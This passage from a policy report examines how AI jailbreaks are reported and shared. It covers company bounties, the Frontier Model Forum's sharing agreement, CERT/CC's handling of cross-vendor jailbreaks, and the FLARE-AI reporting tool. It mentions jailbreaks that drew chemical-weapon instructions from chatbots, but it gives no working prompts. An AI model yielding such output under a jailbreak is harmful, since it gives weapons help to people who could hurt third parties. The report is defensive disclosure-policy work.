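Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the biological and cyber channels differ because Anthropic came under pressure to show that it could handle cyber reports credibly after the government's intervention in June. That seems likely, but there is also a principled reason to treat biology differently. Anthropic's risk report argues that defences against biological weapons are hard to build, and that AI is less likely to help defenders keep up in biology than in cybersecurity. If so, publishing a biological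 finding does less good than publishing a cyber one, and may do more harm. This supports tighter limits on what finders can publish, but AI companies could still warn one another, as they can under the cyber channel.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate slightly when they say that someone outside the bounties has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form in 2025 for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and the company's security policy gives an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. But Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, so a finder could send hazardous material by ordinary email. It is also unclear whether she would have legal protection, because Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its security policy in good faith, but it alone judges whether they have,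 and jailbreaks are outside that policy's scope.

### Companies that mark their own work

The company that built the model also decides whether a jailbreak qualifies. An automated grader leaves less room for dispute than an engineer's opinion, but Anthropic chooses the questions and the passing standard. OpenAI awards smaller prizes at its own discretion. When its GPT-5.5 bounty opened, users of the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected their submission.

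Gleave's organisation tests models for several leading developers before release. Even with these connections, he finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not guarantee that they will act.

Companies do have some reason to grade honestly. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a major change to its classifiers, and if it dismissed real jailbreaks it would be misleading its own engineers. But a company that is frank internally can still be vague in public. Anthropic volunteered that its fixes had been slow, but its report omits how many jailbreaks were involved and how long each stayed open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals, with published figures on how often a company overrules the expert. That would let outsiders spot a company that routinely marks findings down, without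 revealing how any jailbreak works.

### What other AI companies accept

Most AI companies do not offer even this much. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) surveyed the policies of 264 vendors. They took the vendors from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines for each one's policy. They found 168 documents, 48 of which mentioned AI flaws. They sorted the relevant passages by hand, and two of them independently coded a sample of 100 to check that they agreed. They also used archived copies to trace changes back to 2018.

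Jailbreaks came up 11 times in these policies, and only three vendors accepted reports of them. That is 27% of the mentions, but barely 1% of all the vendors in the survey. Harmful output did better, with 10 acceptances in 22 mentions, or 45%. (The paper also gives this figure as 42% in one place, but its own counts support 45%.)

Piao and colleagues divide the vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors):** they say which AI reports they want and which they do not.
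- **Silent (115 vendors):** they accept reports of security flaws but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors):** 96 have no reporting channel that the researchers could find, and the other seven refuse reports about AI.

A proactive vendor may still turn jailbreaks away. Google and OpenAI, both in that group, did not accept them in their public bounties. A silent vendor may be more receptive than its policy suggests. The maker of the coding tool Cursor has fixed a flaw in the tool's AI agent, although its policy does not mention AI. The survey also lacked access to the terms of ten private bounties, and it covers policies only up to August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber channel. It is therefore better evidence of what a finder can learn in advance than of how companies handle reports.

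Many products also run on another company's model. Someone who jailbreaks a shopping assistant may not know whose model it runs on, and the shop may be unable to fix the flaw. Piao and colleagues recommend that such vendors either forward reports to the model's developer or tell finders where to send them.

Google told finders that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first point comes from ordinary software security, where the main concern is that one user will break into another's account. It works well enough when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when the chatbot helps someone make a weapon, because the victims are people who never used it.

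The second reason is probably true, but a partial fix can still make an attack much harder. OpenAI has similarly argued that model flaws do not suit bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", yet it now offers $50,000 for a biological jailbreak. The main difficulty may be that a public programme would attract too many trivial jailbreaks. A company can deal with that by setting a narrow test, as OpenAI has done.

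Google relies on reporting tools inside its products instead of a bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but get no acknowledgement and have nowhere to explain how they got the answer. Google also has a separate form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that submitting it does not guarantee any action.

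### An unanswered report to xAI

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, excludes model problems from its bounty and directs them to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. He attached partly blacked-out screenshots of several seriously harmful answers, including step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

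This is one finder's account of one report, and it does not establish what happened inside the company. Perhaps nobody read the email, or perhaps engineers fixed the problem and never wrote back. Trying the jailbreak again later might help show which happened, but it could produce the dangerous answer again. The finder still has to decide whether to keep waiting or go elsewhere, without a reply to base that decision on.

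Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. This shows that developers worry about liability, but it is weak evidence that they ignore reports because of it, since OpenAI pays people to send it this kind of report. Ignoring a report may not be much safer legally, because the finder keeps a copy of the email and an automated reply is good evidence that it arrived.

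### One jailbreak at three companies

Even a bounty that works perfectly can leave a transferable jailbreak open at other companies. For example, Marlow, the library assistant, gives away the endings of detective novels when a reader asks for a costume list. Suppose the same trick works on Quill and Dewey, rival assistants from two other companies.

The reader who discovers the trick joins Marlow's bounty, signs the confidentiality agreement and submits her prompt on 1 March. Marlow's maker pays her promptly and has a good fix in place by 10 March. She wants to warn the makers of Quill and Dewey, but she is not sure the agreement allows it. Quill's maker has its own bounty, but to enter it she would have to hand over the prompt she has promised to keep secret. Dewey's maker has only an email address that nobody seems to answer. She asks Marlow's maker for permission and hears nothing, so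 she stays quiet.

In June somebody else discovers the costume-list trick and posts it online. It doesn't work on Marlow, but Quill and Dewey start spoiling endings in every library that uses them. Their makers have to start on a fix that Marlow's maker finished three months earlier. The reader could have written to all three companies before signing anything, but she might have lost her reward, so the bounty gave her a reason to tell only one.

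If the jailbreak had produced weapon instructions instead of a novel, fixing it at one company would have achieved even less. Someone who wants to build a chemical weapon can use any capable model that will help, so the information stays within reach until all three companies have fixed the jailbreak. From 10 March, Marlow's maker is the only party that both knows about the jailbreak and is clearly free to share it, but the bounty doesn't require it to tell its competitors.

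## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement among AI labs

An AI company that has fixed a jailbreak can already warn some of its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its founding mandate was to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. So far it has built a private channel between its six members.

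### What the members agreed to share

The channel grew out of informal briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen, the Forum helped notify the relevant researchers at other member companies. It also spent about a year with members' experts and lawyers working out what the companies could tell each other. In March 2025 all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement, which *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as covering vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern".

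Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks. If the makers of Marlow and Quill were both members, Marlow's maker could send the costume-list prompt to Quill's maker. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, so a company might share technical traces left by a group that tried to steal a model. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, a company might tell the other members that its latest model can now give useful help with chemical weapons.

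The Forum deliberately kept this scope narrow. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that a narrow scope connects the teams who work on the gravest risks and spares them reports they can't use. Companies may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, they can use a rival's jailbreak to strengthen their own safeguards or design tests, but not to tell customers that the rival's model is easier to break.

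### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had "successfully shared" information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. These repositories, and the Forum's statement that members may share "artifacts" related to jailbreaks, suggest that members are exchanging working jailbreaks as well as descriptions of them. The Forum does not say whether the repositories include any dangerous outputs.

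The Forum has also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. For example, a hospital planner might ask how a disease spreads through the air, and so might someone who wants to spread it. Refusing every such question would not help the planner, so companies have to decide how much detail a model should give. The Forum's resources include guidance on what models should output and datasets for testing them.

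The update does not report how many jailbreaks members shared, how quickly the others responded, or any measured result. Members could truthfully say they had shared "jailbreak repositories" if one company had sent two small collections to another. The May brief adds that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no example. The Forum promised further updates over the following months, but as of September its *Publications* page listed nothing newer about the channel.

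Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and the Forum to publish how much they use it. Publishing totals would give attackers almost no useful information, but a company could inflate them by sharing many trivial jailbreaks while withholding a serious one. It would be more informative to count how many members' models each shared jailbreak still works on after a month. This would require running the jailbreaks again, which companies already do to check their own fixes.

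Outside evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Google's model did far worse than those from Anthropic and OpenAI, although all three companies had signed the agreement. Perhaps nobody had shared the relevant jailbreaks with Google, or Google had them and did not act on them. Published figures on the channel would help show which explanation is right.

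### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange in which everyone gives and receives information, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and the law often requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

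The Fable 5 dispute involved something like all three. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement, and Amazon shared information by telling Anthropic about the jailbreak, although no intermediary took part. Andy Jassy spoke informally with officials, but the government reacted as if it had received a report of a serious incident. Anthropic's new classifier was part of the response. A proper reporting rule would have specified in advance which jailbreaks a company must report, to which office and how soon.

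The Forum's channel could not have filled that gap, because the channel does not include the government. In slides for a US government workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum said that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It also thinks that governments should avoid automatically requiring companies to report whatever they share with each other, because companies would then share less.

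This is a reasonable worry, and companies would probably stop mentioning near misses first. But it also means that six companies could all know of a serious flaw in their models while no government did. One way to reduce this risk would be to base the duty to report on the flaw's severity, regardless of how the company learned of it. A company would then gain nothing by staying out of the channel.

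Three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may set up a separate body to set standards, including for reporting safety incidents. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that they hope to launch this self-regulator by early 2027. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled inside the administration. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers the new body would have.

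### Why engineers want real examples

A description of a jailbreak is of limited use to an engineer building a safety classifier, because the classifier learns from examples. Developers collect requests it should block and requests it should allow, label them, and train the classifier until its scores separate the two groups. They then test it on requests that were not used in training.

Suppose Quill's engineers hear only that readers can get endings out of Marlow by asking for another document that gives the ending away. They can have a language model invent such requests, and it might suggest cast lists, stage directions and obituaries for the characters. Most of these may not work on Quill, and the costume list, which does, might not be among them. If Marlow's maker sends the actual prompt, Quill's engineers can confirm that Quill is vulnerable, generate variations on it, and check that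 their new classifier catches the prompt. Even a short message is valuable because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

The engineers also need harmless requests that resemble the attack. A teacher putting on a school play might ask Quill for a costume list, and a classifier trained only on attacks would probably block her request.

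Artificial examples can sometimes replace real ones. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, listed signs that a conversation about nuclear weapons might be dangerous. Anthropic then trained and tested a classifier on artificial prompts based on the list. According to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse*, using hundreds of artificial cases avoided disclosing classified information or users' data. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that in tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless conversations.

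These are good results, but a few hundred cases are too few to show that false alarms will be rare in practice. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a test with 100 of them. Anthropic says early data from real conversations also suggests the classifier works well.

Anthropic said it would share its "approach" with the Forum, in the hope that other developers would build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Sharing the approach is safer than sharing the classifier or the list of warning signs, but each company would still have to do most of the work itself.

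### Prompts, datasets, classifiers and test results

The most useful information that companies can share with each other also tends to do the most damage if it leaks, though estimates of that damage are partly guesswork.

| What a company sends | Usefulness to the recipient | Damage if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw jailbreak prompts | Very high: engineers can reproduce the flaw, generate variations and test a fix | High until every affected company has a fix, since anyone can copy them |
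| A filtered dataset, without the working attacks or the most hazardous details | High for training, but poor for checking whether a particular attack works | Moderate: it shows which subjects worry experts, and a skilled attacker might fill in what is missing |
| A trained classifier | High if it suits the recipient's model and policies, and it saves the most time | Potentially high and hard to undo: attackers could test attempts against their own copy, where nobody would notice |
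| Test results | Low for building a fix, but good for deciding what to fix first | Low, although they point attackers to the weakest model |

A trained classifier looks like the safest of the first three because it contains no readable list of attacks. But if all six members used the same one, a jailbreak that got past it might work on all their models. A company that receives a classifier without its training data will also struggle to correct the classifier's mistakes. Companies would probably do better to share data and train their own classifiers, which are less likely to have the same weaknesses.

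For most jailbreaks, sending every member a filtered dataset seems best. Companies with vulnerable models also need the raw prompt, but only a few of their engineers have to see it. The company sharing the jailbreak can often find out which rivals are vulnerable by trying it on their public models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent body could securely host shared datasets for training classifiers. If companies could train there without downloading the data, there would be fewer copies to leak.

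### The campaign against model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported a different use of the Forum. According to people familiar with the matter, the three companies were sharing information through it to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when an outsider violates a company's terms of service by collecting its model's outputs to train a competing model.

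Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, cites Anthropic's disclosure in February that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had made 16 million exchanges with Claude, probably to train a competing model. A company that spots such accounts can tell the others what patterns to look for among their own customers.

The Frontier Model Forum presents this as a safety problem. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that a copy can pick up much of the original's ability without its safeguards. For instance, a model trained on code written by a stronger one may become good at hacking without learning when to refuse. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, added in his 4 June testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), that the danger grows when the copier releases its model openly, because attackers can then use it without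 any safeguards.

That argument is sound but incomplete. The danger comes from releasing a capable model without safeguards, and a developer that trained one without distillation would create the same danger, so stopping distillation mainly delays it. Meserole overstates the case when he says that no effort to secure critical infrastructure will work without a parallel effort against distillation, since he also describes attackers who already use the leading companies' models directly.

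The companies also have a clear commercial motive. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reports that US officials estimate unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits. Others object to how the companies frame the issue. LawAI questions the common assumption that distillation is theft, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the Forum's work as part of a new round of American technology controls.

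The campaign therefore serves both purposes, but the companies would have reason to run it even if it did nothing for safety. This makes it weak evidence of how well the channel handles jailbreaks. A company loses almost nothing by warning rivals about a copier, and the warning hurts only an outside competitor. If it warns them about a jailbreak, however, it can reveal that its own model was weak, and it helps them improve theirs for free.

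The safety argument may also matter legally. The agreement lets members use shared information only for safety and security, so sharing information about copiers is easiest to justify if copying is a safety problem. Without that justification, the sharing would look more like competitors working together to protect their profits.

### Who controls the channel

The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders have to rely on its summaries. These describe what members may share and how they may use it, but they mention no duty to share a serious jailbreak, no deadline for fixing one, and no penalty for a member that misuses a rival's information. Since the arrangement is voluntary, a company can presumably receive much more information than it shares.

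The Forum has good reasons to keep some of the terms private. Details of how members store and send jailbreaks could help a thief, and the suspected leak from Microsoft's early-warning programme for security firms suggests that even vetted recipients are a risk. But the Forum could publish members' duties to each other without making anything easier to steal.

The companies also control how their findings are graded, because their experts wrote the Forum's new scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, according to statements from Amazon and Anthropic that the Forum published. Technology companies likewise run some of the shared lists that their platforms use to block terrorist material. The AI companies' staff know the systems best, and the companies would be reluctant to give their findings to outsiders. But six companies that find the same kind of jailbreak expensive to fix might sincerely agree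 that it isn't very serious.

Trade secrets limit the useful detail members can share. To explain why a jailbreak got past its classifier, a company might have to reveal how it trains the classifier or which signals the classifier relies on. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property, and the list of permitted uses presumably helps. But an engineer who has read a rival's explanation cannot forget it when designing her own company's next model.

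### Antitrust law and the 2015 Act

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing jailbreaks is unlikely to violate this law, but a conversation about a jailbreak could easily turn to a rival's release date for its next model. Sharing information about customers who copy their models is riskier, because a court might regard it as a boycott if several companies agreed to refuse the same customers.

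The Forum says its arrangements comply with antitrust law, but Meserole told Congress that companies need clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export-control law. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government. Eight days later, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5, which must have made companies' lawyers more cautious.

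The main law on such sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats if they follow its rules, such as removing irrelevant personal details. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law and shields what companies give the government from public-records requests. A contract between the Forum's members cannot provide these protections because it binds only those who sign it.

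These protections are in force in early December 2026, but they expire on 11 December unless Congress acts. The Act briefly expired during the 2025 government shutdown, and a stopgap funding bill set the new date in September 2026 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses so far. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

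Even while the Act is in force, it is unclear whether it covers jailbreaks. Congress wrote it years before ChatGPT, and the text does not mention jailbreaks. The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include methods of defeating a security control. A safety classifier might count as a security control, but the Act defines these as protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its data, and a classifier that blocks questions about weapons protects people outside the system. The Act also excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service, and a user who types a jailbreak into her own account may have done nothing more.

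A company's warning to its rivals about a jailbreak has the strongest claim to protection when the jailbreak helps people break into computers, because the warning is meant to protect computer systems from attack. The claim is much weaker when the jailbreak helps with a biological weapon, so the law may give companies the least protection for sharing some of the most dangerous findings. Companies might share them anyway, since it is hard to see who would sue over such a warning, but a cautious lawyer could still delay one for days. Congress could settle the question by adding AI safeguards to the Act's definitions when it next renews the law.

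### Companies outside the Forum

The agreement still leaves out many developers whose models the same jailbreak might affect. SpaceXAI, which sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, is not a member, and neither is DeepSeek. In February the Forum said it intended to try voluntary sharing with outside firms, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. In May it said it was also exploring sharing with governments. It named no companies and gave no date for either plan.

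Pilots are a sensible first step because the Forum could send a new participant test results or filtered datasets and hold back working jailbreaks until it had reason to trust the company. Chinese developers would be much harder to include. Export controls may restrict what American companies can send them, and three members are using the Forum to stop Chinese firms from copying their models. A Chinese company might reasonably doubt a warning from the Forum, or suspect that replying would reveal something about its own model.

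Meserole argues that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. That is probably true for members, who already have the contracts and know whom to call. Stronger channels would do much less for the reader who discovered the costume-list trick. Only companies can use the channel, so she would have to report the trick to one and hope it passed her warning on.

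## CERT/CC and FLARE-AI: one coordinator for many affected companies

Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' software can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CERT/CC has accepted reports from outsiders since 1988 and passes them on to the affected companies. It has handled jailbreaks this way at least once. FLARE-AI, an online form released in the summer of 2026, should make it easier to send such reports to CERT/CC and other recipients at the same time.

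### How CERT/CC runs a case

The finder starts by filling in CERT/CC's online *Vulnerability Reporting Form* with the product, its version, a technical description and, if possible, a working demonstration. She can use a pseudonym and add private comments that CERT/CC will not share with companies. Staff decide whether to take the case, and they turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack time. According to *Report a Vulnerability*, CERT/CC gives priority to flaws that affect several companies or threaten safety, critical infrastructure or national security. It also favours industries that are new to disclosure, which should help AI reports.

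Analysts try to confirm the flaw and then contact the companies. Each company can follow the case on VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a website where it reads the report and replies to CERT/CC. CERT/CC asks whether the flaw is real, whether the company has already fixed it and, if not, when a fix might be ready. A company that discovers a flaw affecting other companies' products can also start a case, and CERT/CC will withhold its name from them on request. Marlow's maker could have used an arrangement like this to warn its rivals without revealing that its own product had failed.

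CERT/CC admits people to VINCE if it already trusts their email addresses, and puts others through a "two-person validation process". After that, an administrator at each company normally decides which colleagues to add. This is reasonable for most software flaws, but it gives CERT/CC little control over how many people see a case. A clearinghouse that handled working weapons jailbreaks would need to be stricter.

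The embargo typically lasts 45 days from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the company. In that time the companies develop patches, and CERT/CC warns others whose products contain the faulty component. Before publication, the company or CERT/CC gives the flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. CERT/CC usually shows the companies and the finder a draft of its Vulnerability Note one or two weeks before publishing it.

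CERT/CC introduced the 45-day rule in late 2000 (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). The rule applies whether or not a patch exists, but CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing something basic, such as an operating system. The security firm Trail of Bits gives companies 90 days. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120 days but cuts this to seven if attackers are exploiting the flaw.

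If a company does not reply, CERT/CC warns the makers of products that depend on the faulty one, sends the company a reminder, and publishes anyway. When a finder deals with a company directly, CERT/CC considers the company non-responsive after at least two weeks of silence, provided that the agreed embargo has passed or, if nobody set a date, that six weeks have gone by since the company's last response. The finder may then publish, preferably after giving the company a few days' notice. When xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, there was no coordinator to set a deadline, so the company lost nothing by staying silent.

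CERT/CC makes the final decision about what it publishes, but it tells finders that they own their information and may disclose it at any time. This is far more permissive than the confidentiality terms of the AI companies' biological bounties. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC defends its deadline by arguing that finders who see no responsible way to publish often feel forced to publish on their own.

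The same policy lets CERT/CC tell anyone it trusts about a flaw early if they can help solve it. That can include companies whose products are not vulnerable, operators of critical infrastructure, and CERT/CC's sponsors. Its main sponsor for this work is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so the government may learn of a flaw well before the public does.

### A file-name flaw with 180 days of embargo

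In 2026 the researcher Tomas Illuminati reported a flaw that affected many Mac programs. Apple's file system treats certain different spellings of a file name as the same name, but some programs that are supposed to leave particular files alone compare names character by character. An attacker could therefore overwrite a protected file by using another of those spellings.

CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026) shows that CERT/CC notified Apple on 20 May, the Apache Software Foundation a week later, the Dart programming language project on 10 June, and the makers of Deno, a tool for running code, on 26 June. These dates suggest that CERT/CC was still identifying projects to warn more than five weeks after it notified Apple.

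Apache Commons, one of the foundation's projects, disagreed that there was a flaw. It replied on 11 June that any fault would lie in programs that used its code carelessly, but it offered to help build a safer feature. CERT/CC included this objection in the public note, published on 16 November with four CVE numbers for four different products. That was 180 days after Apple's notice, four times the standard embargo. CERT/CC thanked the projects for acting quickly, so the delay probably came from the number of parties involved more than from any one of them being slow.

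### Two jailbreaks that worked on many chatbots

CERT/CC had used much the same process for jailbreaks a year earlier. Two researchers had each reported a technique that worked on several companies' chatbots with almost identical wording. David Kuzsmar's technique affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and Jacob Liddle's affected seven of those eight.

According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), five companies received notice on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, whose chatbot is Grok, only on 8 April. CERT/CC published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but thought that a weakness common to so many systems made an attack more likely. It gave the jailbreaks its own tracking numbers but no CVE numbers.

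The note gives much less detail about what happened next. It states that various companies sent statements and changed their services, but it prints only DeepSeek's statement, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. It marks DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first technique but also lists it among the services that the technique worked on. Because the note includes no statements from the other six companies, readers cannot tell which of them had fixed the problem by the day the techniques became public.

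CERT/CC warned several competitors at once, which no bounty or company channel does for an outside finder. Its note describes the techniques in general terms and leaves out the exact prompts, much as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend. But since outsiders often cannot tell when a hosted chatbot has changed, CERT/CC should also have rerun both jailbreaks on the day of publication and reported how often they still worked on each service.

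### From a 2025 proposal to FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop and the 34-author paper that followed in 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the paper called for a standard flaw report, legal protection for finders who act in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would send each report to everyone who could help, from suppliers of training data to app developers and government agencies. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public, and consider companies' requests for more time.

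In *FLARE-AI*, published on 30 June 2026, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues describe a tool that provides the standard report and the routing. To design it, they compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, and some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. The comparison identified five problems.

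| Problem | What the comparison found | What FLARE-AI does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers did not know of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew of CERT/CC | Lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each |
| It is unclear what each channel accepts | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three, and OpenAI's channels overlap | Accepts every kind of flaw and sorts reports with a few opening questions |
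| Forms collect different information | They have between 7 and 53 fields, and most omit details that developers need, such as the model's version | Requires six fields and offers up to 30 |
| Recipients seldom share reports | Eight of the 12 coordinate with other organisations in some way, but there is little evidence that developers tell competitors | Sends one report to several recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Only one system gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | Refuses such reports and directs finders to the proper authorities |

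Only three of the 12 systems let finders stay anonymous, and only CERT/CC and Google ask whether a flaw is already public. It is odd that the others don't ask, since a developer ought to deal with a public jailbreak first. Longpre and colleagues examined most of the forms in mid-2025, so their comparison does not cover the more open channel for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic set up a year later.

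### One report's route

Suppose the reader who discovered the costume-list trick had used FLARE-AI in March instead of joining Marlow's bounty. On the form, she first answers that the flaw has not already caused harm, that someone with bad intent could use it, and that it does not involve child sexual abuse material. These answers make hers a vulnerability report, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. She names Marlow, Quill and Dewey, explains how to reproduce the trick, and says when she hopes to publish.

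FLARE-AI converts her answers into a JSON-LD file, which labels each piece of information in a standard way. A recipient's software can then sort the report by model or severity without anyone retyping it. The tool suggests the makers of the three assistants as recipients, along with suitable coordinators and databases, and she chooses among them. She can also download the file and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so someone who hacked it would not find a store of unfixed jailbreaks.

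If she chooses CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and the institute's AI Security Incident Response Team review it and arrange disclosure with the companies if they think it is warranted. The makers of Quill and Dewey could have heard about the trick in March, three months before it appeared online.

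Sending one report to many places is dangerous because some of the possible recipients are public databases. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give those databases only public information and give developers the full technical details. These controls need to work every time, because if they failed, a finder who ticked an extra box could accidentally publish a working jailbreak.

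Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called FLARE-AI a demo and said that at launch it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. They did not name these organisations, but Carnegie Mellon identifies VINCE as one of the connected routes. For other recipients, the tool gave the finder a file to send and a list of suggested addressees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but this does not commit them to reading the reports they receive. FLARE-AI's developers do not appear to have announced any more connections since.

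The largest change came on 17 September, when CISA moved its own casework to a new platform, VINCE-NT (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). CERT/CC still runs the original VINCE, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT. Unless FLARE-AI connects to both platforms, finders may have to file the same flaw twice, which its developers set out to prevent. CISA describes VINCE-NT as a tool for handling flaws that may receive a CVE number (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). The two jailbreaks of 2025 received no CVE numbers, so it is unclear whether VINCE-NT would take similar cases.

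FLARE-AI can do the Disclosure Coordination Center's job of passing reports to companies, but it leaves the decisions to others. It cannot judge whether a jailbreak is serious, set an embargo, or follow up with a company that has not answered. CERT/CC can do these things for a report it accepts, but it chooses which cases to take and has many other vulnerabilities to handle.

### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse

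Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a new clearinghouse that would accept reports year-round from users and researchers whose identities it had checked. It would grade each jailbreak on a common scale that all the leading developers had helped to write. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the developers share their fixes.

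After the embargo, the finder could publish her work under her own name and collect a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long developers took to fix each model's flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as a first step towards such a clearinghouse, and say that organisations including SecureBio and Guidelight have overlapping proposals.

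Simultaneous notice would have helped in June 2026, when officials heard about the Fable 5 jailbreak from Amazon's chief executive and Anthropic had to guess which report the officials meant. But sending a working prompt to everyone at once gives it to the most people before anyone has a fix. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by testing each company's public models first and sending the prompt only to companies whose models failed.

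The published figures would be valuable because companies control almost everything that outsiders now know about how long fixes take. They would also give a developer a reason to dispute every grade, especially if it helped fund the clearinghouse. Developers should help write the scale, but they should not be able to veto a grade.

### Embargoes without a patch

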